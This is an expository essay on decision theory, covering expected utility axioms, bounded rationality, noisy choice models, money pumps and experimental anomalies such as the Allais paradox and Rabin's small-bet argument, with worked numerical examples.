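# Are people bounded agents or approximate expected utility maximisers?

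## What it means to maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory is about choices people must make before they know how things will turn out, such as whether to carry an umbrella, insure a house or change careers. Its central rule is to multiply, for each option, how much one wants each possible outcome by how likely that outcome is, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. Economists have long used the rule to describe and predict behaviour, and philosophers study it mostly as a standard of rational choice. Psychologists have documented many choices that break it.

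Researchers disagree about how closely people follow the rule. Some hold that people follow it approximately. Others think that people have stable preferences of a different form, make the best use of a limited capacity to think, or do not maximise anything. All of these positions depend on what "maximising expected utility" means, and the phrase has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### The formula

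A lottery, in the vocabulary of the theory, is an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the person's utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

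Suppose that a woman's utility for a sum of money is its square root, and that she can have either $30 for sure or a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The $30 has a utility of √30, or about 5.48, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.00. She maximises expected utility by taking the $30, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. The gamble is worth $25 to her, since the square root of 25 is 5, and economists call this sum her certainty equivalent for the gamble. If her utility were proportional to money, she would take the gamble. An expected utility maximiser can therefore be cautious about risk, and the theory represents that caution as a curve in the utility function.

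The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that each additional coin is worth less to a person the richer they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats his example of a ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of winning 20,000. Bernoulli thought that a rich man had good reason to buy it and a pauper did not. Using the square root of total wealth as utility gives the same result. A man whose only wealth is 9,000 ducats has an expected utility of 94.9 if he keeps them and 70.7 if he buys the ticket, so he keeps them. For a man with a million ducats, buying the ticket raises expected utility from 1,000 to about 1,000.5, so he buys it.

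Maximising expected utility does not require people to be selfish or to care only about money. Outcomes can be anything a person might prefer, from a cash prize to the course of a whole life. Someone who would rather give to charity than have a good dinner assigns the donation a higher utility.

Maximising expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so carrying it is better. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The sizes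 of the gaps between utilities must therefore be meaningful, which raises the question of where they come from.

### The axioms and the theorem

Gambles can be used to measure how far apart a person's options are in utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we offer him a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until he no longer cares whether he gets the lottery or Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

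This procedure takes for granted that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern removed that assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), started instead from a person's preferences between lotteries, and asked what those preferences must be like for the formula to fit them. In the modern statement of their result there are four conditions, or axioms:

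- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers.

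The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, then pay a little to get A back. She now has what she began with, less the payment, and could repeat the same trades.

Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, because many people would deny that any chance of death could be worth taking for $10. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a very small chance of death.

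Whether completeness is plausible depends on what a preference is. If it is what a person chooses, completeness holds automatically, because she must choose something. If it is a judgement that one thing is better than another, she may have no judgement about, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty.

Independence matters most in the later disputes. Suppose the woman who preferred $30 to an even chance of $100 must now also win a coin toss to get her pick. On tails she receives nothing, whichever she picked, so her options are a 50% chance of $30 and a 25% chance of $100. Since tails brings the same result either way, independence requires her to still pick the $30. The formula gives the same ranking, with expected utilities of 2.74 for the $30 option and 2.50 for the $100 option. Many people choose inconsistently across similar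 pairs, as the economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 with a now famous set of choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that, of any two lotteries, she prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Her preferences fix this function except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the preferences the function represents, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally have utilities of 1, 4 and 5.

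The reasoning behind the theorem is short enough to sketch. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some chance of the best against the worst, and that chance becomes its utility. By independence, one can then swap the outcome for its matching gamble inside any larger lottery. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam turns into a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, because half of 3/4 is 3/8, and 3/8 is also the expected utility of the lottery. After enough swaps every lottery is a chance of Cardiff against Amsterdam, and the traveller prefers the larger chance. (The proof also assumes that he treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to a simple one with the same overall odds.)

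On this construction, utilities are derived from preferences and do not explain them. They do not measure well-being either. Two travellers who both rank Cardiff first might have identical preferences among all lotteries, even though one would be delighted to go there and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are on a fair roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. On his account, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows considers rain more likely. If all her preferences meet Savage's axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities along with her utilities.

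### Choices, minds and norms

Calling someone an expected utility maximiser can mean that some utility function fits her choices, that her mind in some way estimates probabilities and utilities and combines them, or that she ought to maximise expected utility. The theorem applies directly only to the claim about choices. It shows that a utility function fits her choices if they satisfy the axioms, but not whether any real person's choices do.

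A model can fit a person's choices well without describing what goes on in their mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser, takes a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences between actions stay the same. A representation theorem still assigns Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. The case is far-fetched, and one could object that no such mind is possible, but that is a psychological claim about how desires and choices are connected, and it needs evidence from outside the theorem.

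The claim about choices is enough for many purposes in economics. Someone forecasting demand for insurance does not need to know how buyers decide, provided the forecast is right. The claim about the mind matters more when circumstances change, because two mechanisms that lead to the same choices in familiar situations may lead to different ones in new situations.

The claim about what people ought to do needs its own argument. One argument is that if a person faces the same gamble many times, with independent results, her average utility per round will very probably be close to the expected utility. This argument doesn't apply to choices people make only a few times, such as a career or a spouse. The philosopher Lyle Zynda set out another argument, based on the axioms, in three premises: the axioms are requirements of rational preference; a utility function and a set of probabilities can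 represent anyone who obeys them; and anyone they can represent in this way really has those utilities and degrees of belief. If all three are true, a person who fails to prefer acts with higher expected utility violates a requirement of rationality. Only the second premise is a mathematical result. Critics dispute the first, for example by questioning whether the independence axiom is a requirement of rationality, and the examples of the bank machine and the injured Holmes cast doubt on the third.

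Economists often make claims about both how people choose and how they should choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* contrasts them with chemists, who describe benzene molecules but don't advise them. The two kinds of claim need separate support, because people may break the axioms even if there are good arguments for following them.

### When the claim about choices is empty

Suppose a man chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No utility function over the three fruits fits his choices, because the apple would need a higher utility than itself. Describing the outcomes more finely removes the contradiction, because "an apple instead of a banana" and "an apple instead of a cherry" then count as different outcomes. Taken to its limit, this method assigns utility 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to everything else he might have done.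 By this standard he always maximises utility, and so does a falling stone. But the function can be written only after he has chosen, so it doesn't help predict his next choice.

Philosophers have replied to this worry in two ways. Some restrict what may count as a difference between outcomes. Others accept that the theory can fit any behaviour and treat it as a framework for describing what people believe and want. The second approach may be useful for other purposes, but it makes it trivial that people maximise expected utility, so a factual dispute about whether they do requires restrictions on what counts as a difference between outcomes.

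Two restrictions are enough to make the claim testable. The investigator must fix the outcomes in advance, for example as the amount of money a person receives, and one stable utility function must fit all of that person's choices over the period in question. In the coin example, if a woman strictly prefers $30 to an even chance of $100, the utility of $30 must be more than half that of $100, counting the utility of nothing as zero. Halving both chances doesn't change this inequality, so she must also prefer a 50% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $100. This holds for every utility function over money, so the experimenter does not need to know hers. If she strictly prefers the $30 option in one pair and the $100 option in the other, no such function can represent her choices.

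Stability matters because people make the choices being compared at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that people change their minds, so a conflict between what someone prefers today and what she prefers tomorrow does not show that her preferences are inconsistent at any one moment. Evidence that someone breaks transitivity or independence therefore depends on the assumption that her tastes did not change between the choices, which is more plausible over ten minutes in a laboratory than over ten years.

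Deciding how finely to describe the outcomes is harder, since a description can also be too coarse. Going home with nothing after turning down a sure $30 may be worse than going home with nothing when no sure option was offered. Meacham and Weisberg discuss a shopper who drives across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but will not make the same trip to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could say that she enjoys a bargain and that $10 off $50 is a better one. Meacham and Weisberg answer that if utility includes every impulse, habit and bias, it is just whatever part of a preference is not explained by belief, and the claim that people maximise it is no longer interesting.

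That objection seems right when someone makes up a new explanation after each choice. It is less convincing when an investigator says beforehand that a shopper has a taste for bargains and then has to find that taste in other choices, such as how much the same shopper will pay for a coat with a marked-down price tag.

### What "approximately" can mean

The serious claim is that people satisfy the axioms approximately, and hardly anyone claims that they do so without exception. "Approximately" can mean at least three different things.

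Approximately maximising expected utility can mean rarely making choices that, alone or together, break an axiom of expected utility theory. To measure this, one counts the sets of choices in which a person could have broken an axiom and reports how often she did.

Approximately maximising expected utility can mean that a person loses little when she departs from the best choice. Utility has no natural unit, but certainty equivalents let us express the loss in money. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of the dollars she wins, so she values an even chance of $100 at $25. If she takes that gamble over a sure $26, she loses the equivalent of $1, but if she takes it over a sure $60, she loses the equivalent of $35.

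Or it can mean that people are right on average, with random error. The woman's estimate of the gamble's worth would then vary from day to day around $25. She would sometimes turn down $30 for it, but over many such choices she would take the $30 more often than not.

A person can do well on one of the three and badly on another. Someone who always takes the gamble over $26 is wrong every time but loses very little. Someone else might choose well in a thousand small matters and put her whole pension into one bad investment, so her errors are rare but ruinous. A third person's valuations might be right on average but so noisy that she errs often and loses a lot. The direction of the errors also matters. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large group, so a theory that ignores them may still predict how a market behaves, but errors that most people make in the same direction do not cancel,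 however large the group.

Meacham and Weisberg raise a more general problem. If "approximately" is read loosely enough, the claim that people approximately satisfy the axioms is trivially true. They propose that the claim is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes people better, and they think several do. They are right about the triviality, but their remedy seems too strict, because engineers are right to call Newton's mechanics approximately true of bridges even though Einstein's is more accurate. The claim needs a stated measure of error and a stated purpose for which the error is small enough. Whether rival theories describe people better is a separate question.

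### Bounded agents

A bounded agent is a chooser with limited time, information, memory and computation. The idea comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, who in 1955 set out to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have in their environments. Economic man knows all his options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve whatever optimisation problem they pose. That last ability is demanding, because even thirty yes-or-no decisions can be combined into more than a billion plans.

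Everyone is a bounded agent in this sense, even if people come close to maximising expected utility. The disagreement is over how these limits affect people's choices. They might only cause small, scattered departures from what a perfect maximiser would choose, or they might lead people to choose by a quite different method.

The limits also complicate the claim about what people ought to do, because a standard for judging decisions differs from advice on how to make them. The axioms of arithmetic settle which sums are correct, but they are a poor way to teach a child to add. Savage saw this difficulty for expected utility in the case of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so to comply fully with the theory she would have to work it out before betting, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether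 one could improve the theory by accounting for the effort of thinking within it. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

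## The view that people approximately maximise expected utility

Those who think that people approximately maximise expected utility accept that people cannot work out the expected utility of every way of spending an afternoon. They claim that the theory predicts choices well, at least in the areas where economists use it, and that people can choose in line with it without doing the calculation.

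### Predicting choices without describing thoughts

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case for this view with Savage in 1948. They wanted to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although both usually cost more than they pay out on average. Starmer (2004) recounts in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* that they listed five broad facts about gambling and insurance and proposed one utility function for wealth that fits them all. Its curve flattens over some ranges of wealth, where each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and steepens over others, where each extra dollar matters more. Someone whose curve flattens as it approaches their present wealth and steepens above it may pay both to avoid a ruinous loss and to get a small chance of riches. Friedman and Savage chose the curve to fit the facts, so its fit with them is weak evidence. A better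 test is whether the same curve predicts other choices.

They claimed only that, in a certain class of decisions, people choose "as if" they had calculated the expected utility of each option from the correct odds. They expected readers to object that nobody consults a wiggly curve before buying insurance, and replied that they were not describing anyone's thoughts. In their view, the only test of the claim is how accurately it predicts those decisions.

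In 1953 Friedman illustrated the point with an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for each ball's best path, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. He does none of this, and if we asked him how he chooses a shot, he might say that he just figures it out. But he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach nearly the same result as the formulas.

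That last step depends on the player being an expert who has played thousands of shots and seen where each ball went. The argument gives good reason to expect people to match the formula where they have had similar practice, but much less reason to expect it of someone choosing a pension for the only time in her life. If the club fits a slower cloth to the table, the formulas give the new best shot at once, but even an expert will miss until he adjusts. To predict how long that takes, we would need to know how he actually judges a shot.

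Friedman held that a hypothesis must include a statement of where it works. The standard formula for a falling body omits air resistance, so it works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Physicists can state where the formula works because they have a fuller theory that includes air resistance. The equivalent for human choice would be a theory of attention, memory and calculation, which the "as if" argument leaves out. So Friedman was right that an unrealistic picture of the mind does not refute a theory of choice, but his argument gives us no way to identify where people's limits will make the theory's predictions fail.

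In 1952 Friedman and Savage argued that few people would deliberately violate the axioms, and took this as some indirect evidence that people tend to avoid flagrant violations in practice. Starmer objects that accepting a principle is different from following it, and that the argument needs evidence connecting the two. Savage himself violated the independence axiom when he first answered Allais's choice problems, although he later changed his answer.

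### Expected utility with random error

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options again. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found this in an early experiment at Harvard in the late 1940s, using gambles for small sums of real money, and many later experiments have found it too. If people always took the option with the higher expected utility, they would switch only when the two options were exactly tied.

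Economists usually deal with the problem by adding random error. They suppose that a person has a stable utility function but compares options imperfectly, so that she is more likely to choose the better option the better it is. A common version, the logit rule, gives the probability that she chooses A over B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[EU(A) − EU(B)] / σ))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and σ is the error scale, which measures how noisy her comparisons are. If A and B have the same expected utility, she chooses each half the time. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) points out that, in a model of this kind, the probability of a mistaken choice falls to zero as σ falls to zero.

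For the woman whose utility is the square root of the dollars she wins, a sure $30 has a utility of 5.48 and an even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5.00. If her error scale is 0.5, she takes the $30 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.48/0.5)), or about 72%. If the sure sum is $26, the gap in utility is 0.10 and she takes the better option about 55% of the time. If it is $60, the gap is 2.75 and she takes the better option more than 99% of the time. A person like this makes many mistakes, but mostly in choices where she loses little utility by choosing wrong.

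Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, tested expected utility in this noisy form against several theories that generalise it. Eighty people chose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, then answered the same questions several days later with the order shuffled and the left and right options swapped. At each session, the experimenters played out the person's preferred gamble from one randomly chosen question for real money. For many participants, Orme and Hey could not show that several of the more general theories described their choices better than expected utility did.

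This gives the approximate view limited support. Failing to show that a rival theory is better does not show that expected utility is right, and even 200 noisy answers may be too few to separate theories whose predictions mostly agree. The comparison also depends on assumptions about errors. Orme and Hey assumed normally distributed errors, which give nearly the same probabilities as the logit rule. In another 1994 study, David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed instead that people have the same chance of making a mistake on every question, however much better one option is.

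Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, fitted both assumptions to the answers of Orme and Hey's 80 participants, combining each with nine theories of preference and penalising theories with more adjustable numbers. A constant chance of error fitted many people better, while normal errors fitted many others better. One theory in which people distort probabilities did especially well when combined with a constant chance of error. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one best account of error for everyone would be seriously misleading. They suggested that a person's mistakes probably depend on how she makes decisions, whereas the "as if" argument was meant to work without describing how people decide.

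Random error also makes the axioms harder to test. If the woman must also win a coin toss to be paid, her options become a 50% chance of $30 and a 25% chance of $100. Both expected utilities halve, and so does the gap between them. With the same error scale, she now takes the $30 option about 62% of the time instead of 72%. If her errors in the two choices are independent, she has a 28% chance of picking $30 in the original choice and $100 after the coin toss is added, and a 17% chance of doing the opposite. She will appear to break independence in nearly half of such pairs, more often in the direction Allais described, even though her utility function never changes.

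Looking at a group's majority choice does not solve the problem. Suppose that 60% of people take the sure $30 nine times in ten and the other 40% almost never take it. Overall, people take the $30 in 54% of choices. Halving the gaps in utility lowers the first group's rate from 90% to 75% and leaves the second group's near zero, so people now take the $30 in only 45% of choices. The majority has switched, even though everyone still maximises expected utility with random error. This kind of error cannot make one person pick the $30 more than half of the time in one version and less than half in the other. To test for that, an experimenter needs repeated answers from the same person.

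The woman may instead compare options perfectly but have tastes that fluctuate. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes this model, called random expected utility, from the model that adds errors to a fixed utility function. If her tastes obey the axioms at every moment, she should take the $30 option equally often with and without the coin toss, because any utility function that favours it in one version favours it in the other. So "expected utility with noise" covers models that make different predictions.

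The error scale is also a problem because utility has no natural unit. Suppose the woman and a more cautious man each choose between a sure $30 and an even chance of $10 or $50. His utility is minus one divided by the number of dollars he wins. The gamble is worth about $26 to her and only about $17 to him, so he has the stronger reason to take the $30. But the difference in utility between the two options is 0.36 on her scale and 0.027 on his. With an error scale of 0.5 for both, she takes the $30 about 67% of the time and he takes it about 51% of the time. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) examines cases like this, where a more cautious person chooses the safer option less often, and recommends utility functions that avoid them. The logit and similar rules are still the most widely used for measuring attitudes to risk, so an estimate of how cautious someone is may partly reflect the economist's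 choice of utility scale.

### Money pumps

Defenders of the approximate view also argue that inconsistent people suffer losses that push them towards the axioms. The usual illustration is the money pump, which is also a familiar defence of transitivity. Suppose that a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a painting for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has A again but is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the swaps.

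Such losses might reduce inconsistency in the market in two ways. The collector may notice that she keeps paying for a painting she already had, and revise one of her preferences. If she never notices, she will lose money until her choices have little effect on the market. Friedman had similarly argued that firms whose habits happen to match profit maximisation prosper and grow, while the others lose resources. Starmer notes that one could take the absence of money pumps in the real world as a sign that most people's preferences are roughly consistent.

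But after losing $3, the collector may protect herself by keeping A and refusing every offer, although she would still pick C if someone offered her a free choice between C and A. Her losses have made her wary of the dealer without making her preferences consistent. A general reluctance to trade what she owns would protect her just as well. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, whose 2001 analysis Starmer cites, showed that people can be immune to money pumps even if their preferences satisfy few or none of the usual conditions of rationality. A dealer would also have to find someone with circular preferences, learn what they were and make enough from each trade to cover his time. The absence of working money pumps is therefore weak evidence that people are consistent.

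The painting example concerns only transitivity, and a dealer needs a different sequence of trades to exploit someone who breaks independence. Suppose a man prefers a sure $30 to an even chance of $100, but prefers a 25% chance of $100 to a 50% chance of $30. He holds a ticket that pays $30 if a coin lands heads. The dealer charges him $1 to replace it with a ticket that gives him an even chance of $100 if the coin lands heads, which is a 25% chance overall. If the coin lands heads, he now has an even chance of $100 and would rather have $30 for sure, so he pays another $1 to change back. He ends up $2 worse off on heads and $1 worse off on tails than if he had kept his first ticket. He can avoid the loss without giving up the preferences that break independence, either by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, or by keeping the new ticket after the toss, as he had planned.

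The argument from losses is more convincing for people who trade often and can quickly see what each mistake costs them. It would be better supported if such people did become more consistent.

### Stakes and experience

Under the logit rule, raising the stakes makes mistakes rarer if the error scale stays the same. If the woman chooses between $3,000 and an even chance of $10,000, the difference in utility between her options is ten times as large as before, and her chance of taking the better one rises from 72% to more than 99.9%. This matches the common intuition that people are more careful with large sums. But the error scale may not stay the same, because the comparison may also be harder when more depends on it.

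Experiments with real payments give the intuition less support than one might expect. Participants in Orme and Hey's study knew that any answer might determine what they earned, but many still changed their answers between sessions. However, any one question had only a 1% chance of counting in a session, so they had little incentive to think hard about it. Payment has also failed to remove a pattern called preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the second bet than to sell the first. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported in 1979 that incentives made this pattern stronger. That is hard to explain if people make such choices only because they have no reason to be careful, although laboratory prizes are too small for us to infer how people choose a house.

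The best evidence Starmer discusses for the effect of experience comes from auctions. People typically ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, although standard theory implies the two sums should be similar. In several experiments this gap shrank when people took part in repeated Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders in such an auction can never do better than bidding their true value, and the same holds for sellers in the corresponding selling auction. Suppose a seller values a mug at $5 but asks for $8, as she might when haggling. If the market price is $6, she keeps the mug and misses a gain of $1. After a few such misses she may learn to ask for $5.

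Starmer reports some support for this explanation from his own work with Graham Loomes and Sugden, and accepts that there may be more than one cause. The result shows that people can learn to bid well in one kind of market, where the rules reward honest bids and bidders see after each round what a bad bid cost them. It is less clear that they learn to satisfy the axioms in general. The seller may have kept the same preferences and only dropped a haggling habit that did not suit the auction. A narrower gap between buying and selling prices also does not show that she has begun to obey independence.

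Professional experience does not always make people's choices consistent. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% preferred the programme with a certain result, but only 22% did when the same results were described as deaths. Starmer notes that practising physicians and students responded similarly. However, the question was hypothetical, and the physicians may have had little relevant practice because physicians do not normally choose between national disease programmes.

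Outside the laboratory, people also tend to have less experience with decisions when the stakes are higher. They buy groceries every week for small sums, but they choose a career, a home or a pension only a few times and may wait decades to learn whether they chose well. Evidence from repeated auctions is therefore least informative about the decisions that matter most to people.

### The model as an idealisation

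In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the model without claiming that it fits people exactly. He points out that all models are wrong in some details, and that their purpose is to pick out interesting and robust patterns. He also thinks that many supposed counterexamples affect only a narrow version of the theory, in which people care about just money and goods. Many of these cases fit the theory if a person's utility can also depend on risk, fairness or regret.

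Schwarz argues that a maximiser need not always be calculating, because the theory concerns which acts people choose and not how they arrive at them. Calculation takes time and effort, so someone who can pick the best act without it does better than someone who reaches the same act by calculating. Most people brush their teeth out of habit, and a woman who has decided to go to the shop for soap does not reconsider at every corner. Habits, plans and rules of thumb take little time or effort, and on Schwarz's account they can be reliable ways of maximising expected utility.

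The earlier worry about emptiness applies to part of this defence. Schwarz suggests that people may place some value on following a habit, carrying out a plan or obeying orders, which makes these acts more likely to maximise their expected utility. As with the shopper's taste for bargains, this is informative only if we can measure the value separately, for instance by finding out how much someone would pay to keep a familiar routine.

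Schwarz admits that the idealisation sometimes fails. People neglect background rates when they judge evidence, forget what they once knew and overlook options that they would have preferred. He imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Almost nobody could do it, although the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the person already accepts. A perfect reasoner would also need an enormous memory. A full set of beliefs needs a probability for every combination of truth and falsehood, and 50 unrelated statements have more than a quadrillion combinations.

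The textbook chapter *Arguments about MEU* ("maximise expected utility") offers a more cautious defence. It compares the theory to a recipe that calls for an oven at 350 degrees, since a cake will bake just as well at 351. People rarely have exact utilities in mind, and their probabilities are often somewhat wrong, but they may be close enough. The chapter applies the theory only to choices that people make by roughly estimating how good and how likely the outcomes are. It sets aside the decision to have a first child, following the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that people cannot know beforehand what having a child will be like for them and that becoming a parent may change what they care about.

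This restriction makes the approximate view easier to defend but less ambitious than Friedman's, which was supposed to hold however people reached their decisions. If the theory covers only choices that people make by roughly following its method, we should expect it to fit those choices well, and we still need to know how many choices people make that way.

Chess shows that the usefulness of the idealisation depends on what one wants to predict. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one of the players has a strategy that guarantees a win or both can force a draw. Two perfect reasoners who cared only about the result would know which of these is true, so before the first move one would resign or both would agree to a draw. The idealisation is therefore useless for predicting how a game between two people will go, although it correctly predicts that a player who sees a checkmate in one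 move will play it.

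## The view that people have stable preferences of another form

Some economists, psychologists and philosophers think that people who break the axioms rank lotteries as steadily as an expected utility maximiser would, but by a different formula. On their view, these people are not trying to maximise expected utility and failing. They start from sets of choices that no utility function fits, but they also need a formula that fits those choices and predicts others.

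### The Allais choices

In 1953 Maurice Allais asked readers to imagine two choices between options with enormous prizes. Economists usually restate the prizes in dollars. One can picture each option as a draw from the same 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
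| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Given a choice between A and B, many people pick A, which makes them rich for certain. When they then choose between C and D, they pick D, because a 10% chance of winning seems hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

An expected utility maximiser cannot strictly prefer both A and D. If she prefers A to B, then

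u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

If she prefers D to C, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m).

The two results contradict each other whatever her utilities are, so no degree of caution about risk can explain the pattern. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by independence they should not affect her choice within either pair. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D, so if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer C to D.

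Allais deliberately chose large sums because he thought that certainty matters most to people when the prize is large compared with what they own. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) puts his smaller prize, 100 million old francs, at about $3.25 million today.

### The common ratio effect

Allais's second example has a simpler structure. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, illustrate it with a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to choose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with both chances divided by four. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first choice implies that u($3,000) is more than 0.8u($4,000), and the second implies that it is less.

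Random error can produce this pattern in an expected utility maximiser, as it did in the coin-toss example, because the gap between the options shrinks. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, therefore asked people for valuations instead of choices. For example, one can ask what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. A maximiser who makes no errors gives the same answer to both questions. Among 900 participants in an online experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. However, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* argues that valuation tests are themselves biased and have little predictive power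 under standard assumptions about expected utility.

The Allais choices are harder to explain this way. The gap in expected utility between A and B is the same as the gap between C and D, so a maximiser whose errors depend only on this gap should choose A as often as C, and therefore A with D no more often than B with C. If people choose A with D clearly more often, we need another explanation or a different account of error.

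### Caution about small bets

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Rabin (2000) showed that a curved utility function cannot plausibly explain caution about small bets. Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, whatever her wealth, and that an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the dollar before it. Let one unit be the utility she would lose if she lost $10.

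Since she refuses the bet, gaining $11 is worth at most one unit to her. If she already had that $11 she would still refuse, so a second $11 must be worth no more than the last $10 of the first $11. Those ten dollars are worth at most 10/11 of the eleven. Each further $11 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the $11 before it, and an unlimited fortune is worth at most

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

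The same reasoning makes losses grow. Losing $11 costs her at least 1.1 units, because the eleventh dollar matters at least as much as the average of the first ten. After that loss she would still refuse the bet, so losing another $10 would hurt at least as much as regaining the $11 would help. Losing another $11 would then cost at least 1.1 times as much as losing the first. Nine such losses come to $99, and they cost at least

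1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹ ≈ 14.9 units.

If expected utility theory is right about her, then because she is reluctant to risk $10, she will also refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning any amount, even $1 billion.

Nobody can observe what a person would do at every level of wealth, but an assumption about a limited range of wealth leads to nearly the same result. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a forum essay, gives the example of Neville, who refuses an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $55 whenever he has less than $20,000. It follows that with $15,000 he would refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility to him at $15,000, losing $1,500 would lower his utility by at least 2,937 units. The first $5,040 of his winnings would add at most 1,143 units and each further dollar less than 0.012, so the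 whole gain would be worth less to him than the loss.

Some readers of the essay replied that people refuse small bets because they suspect a trick, or because the bet isn't worth the bother. If so, we can't learn anything about utility from the refusals. That explanation is plausible for a stranger's coin toss, but less so for a shopper who pays a trusted shop to insure a cheap kettle.

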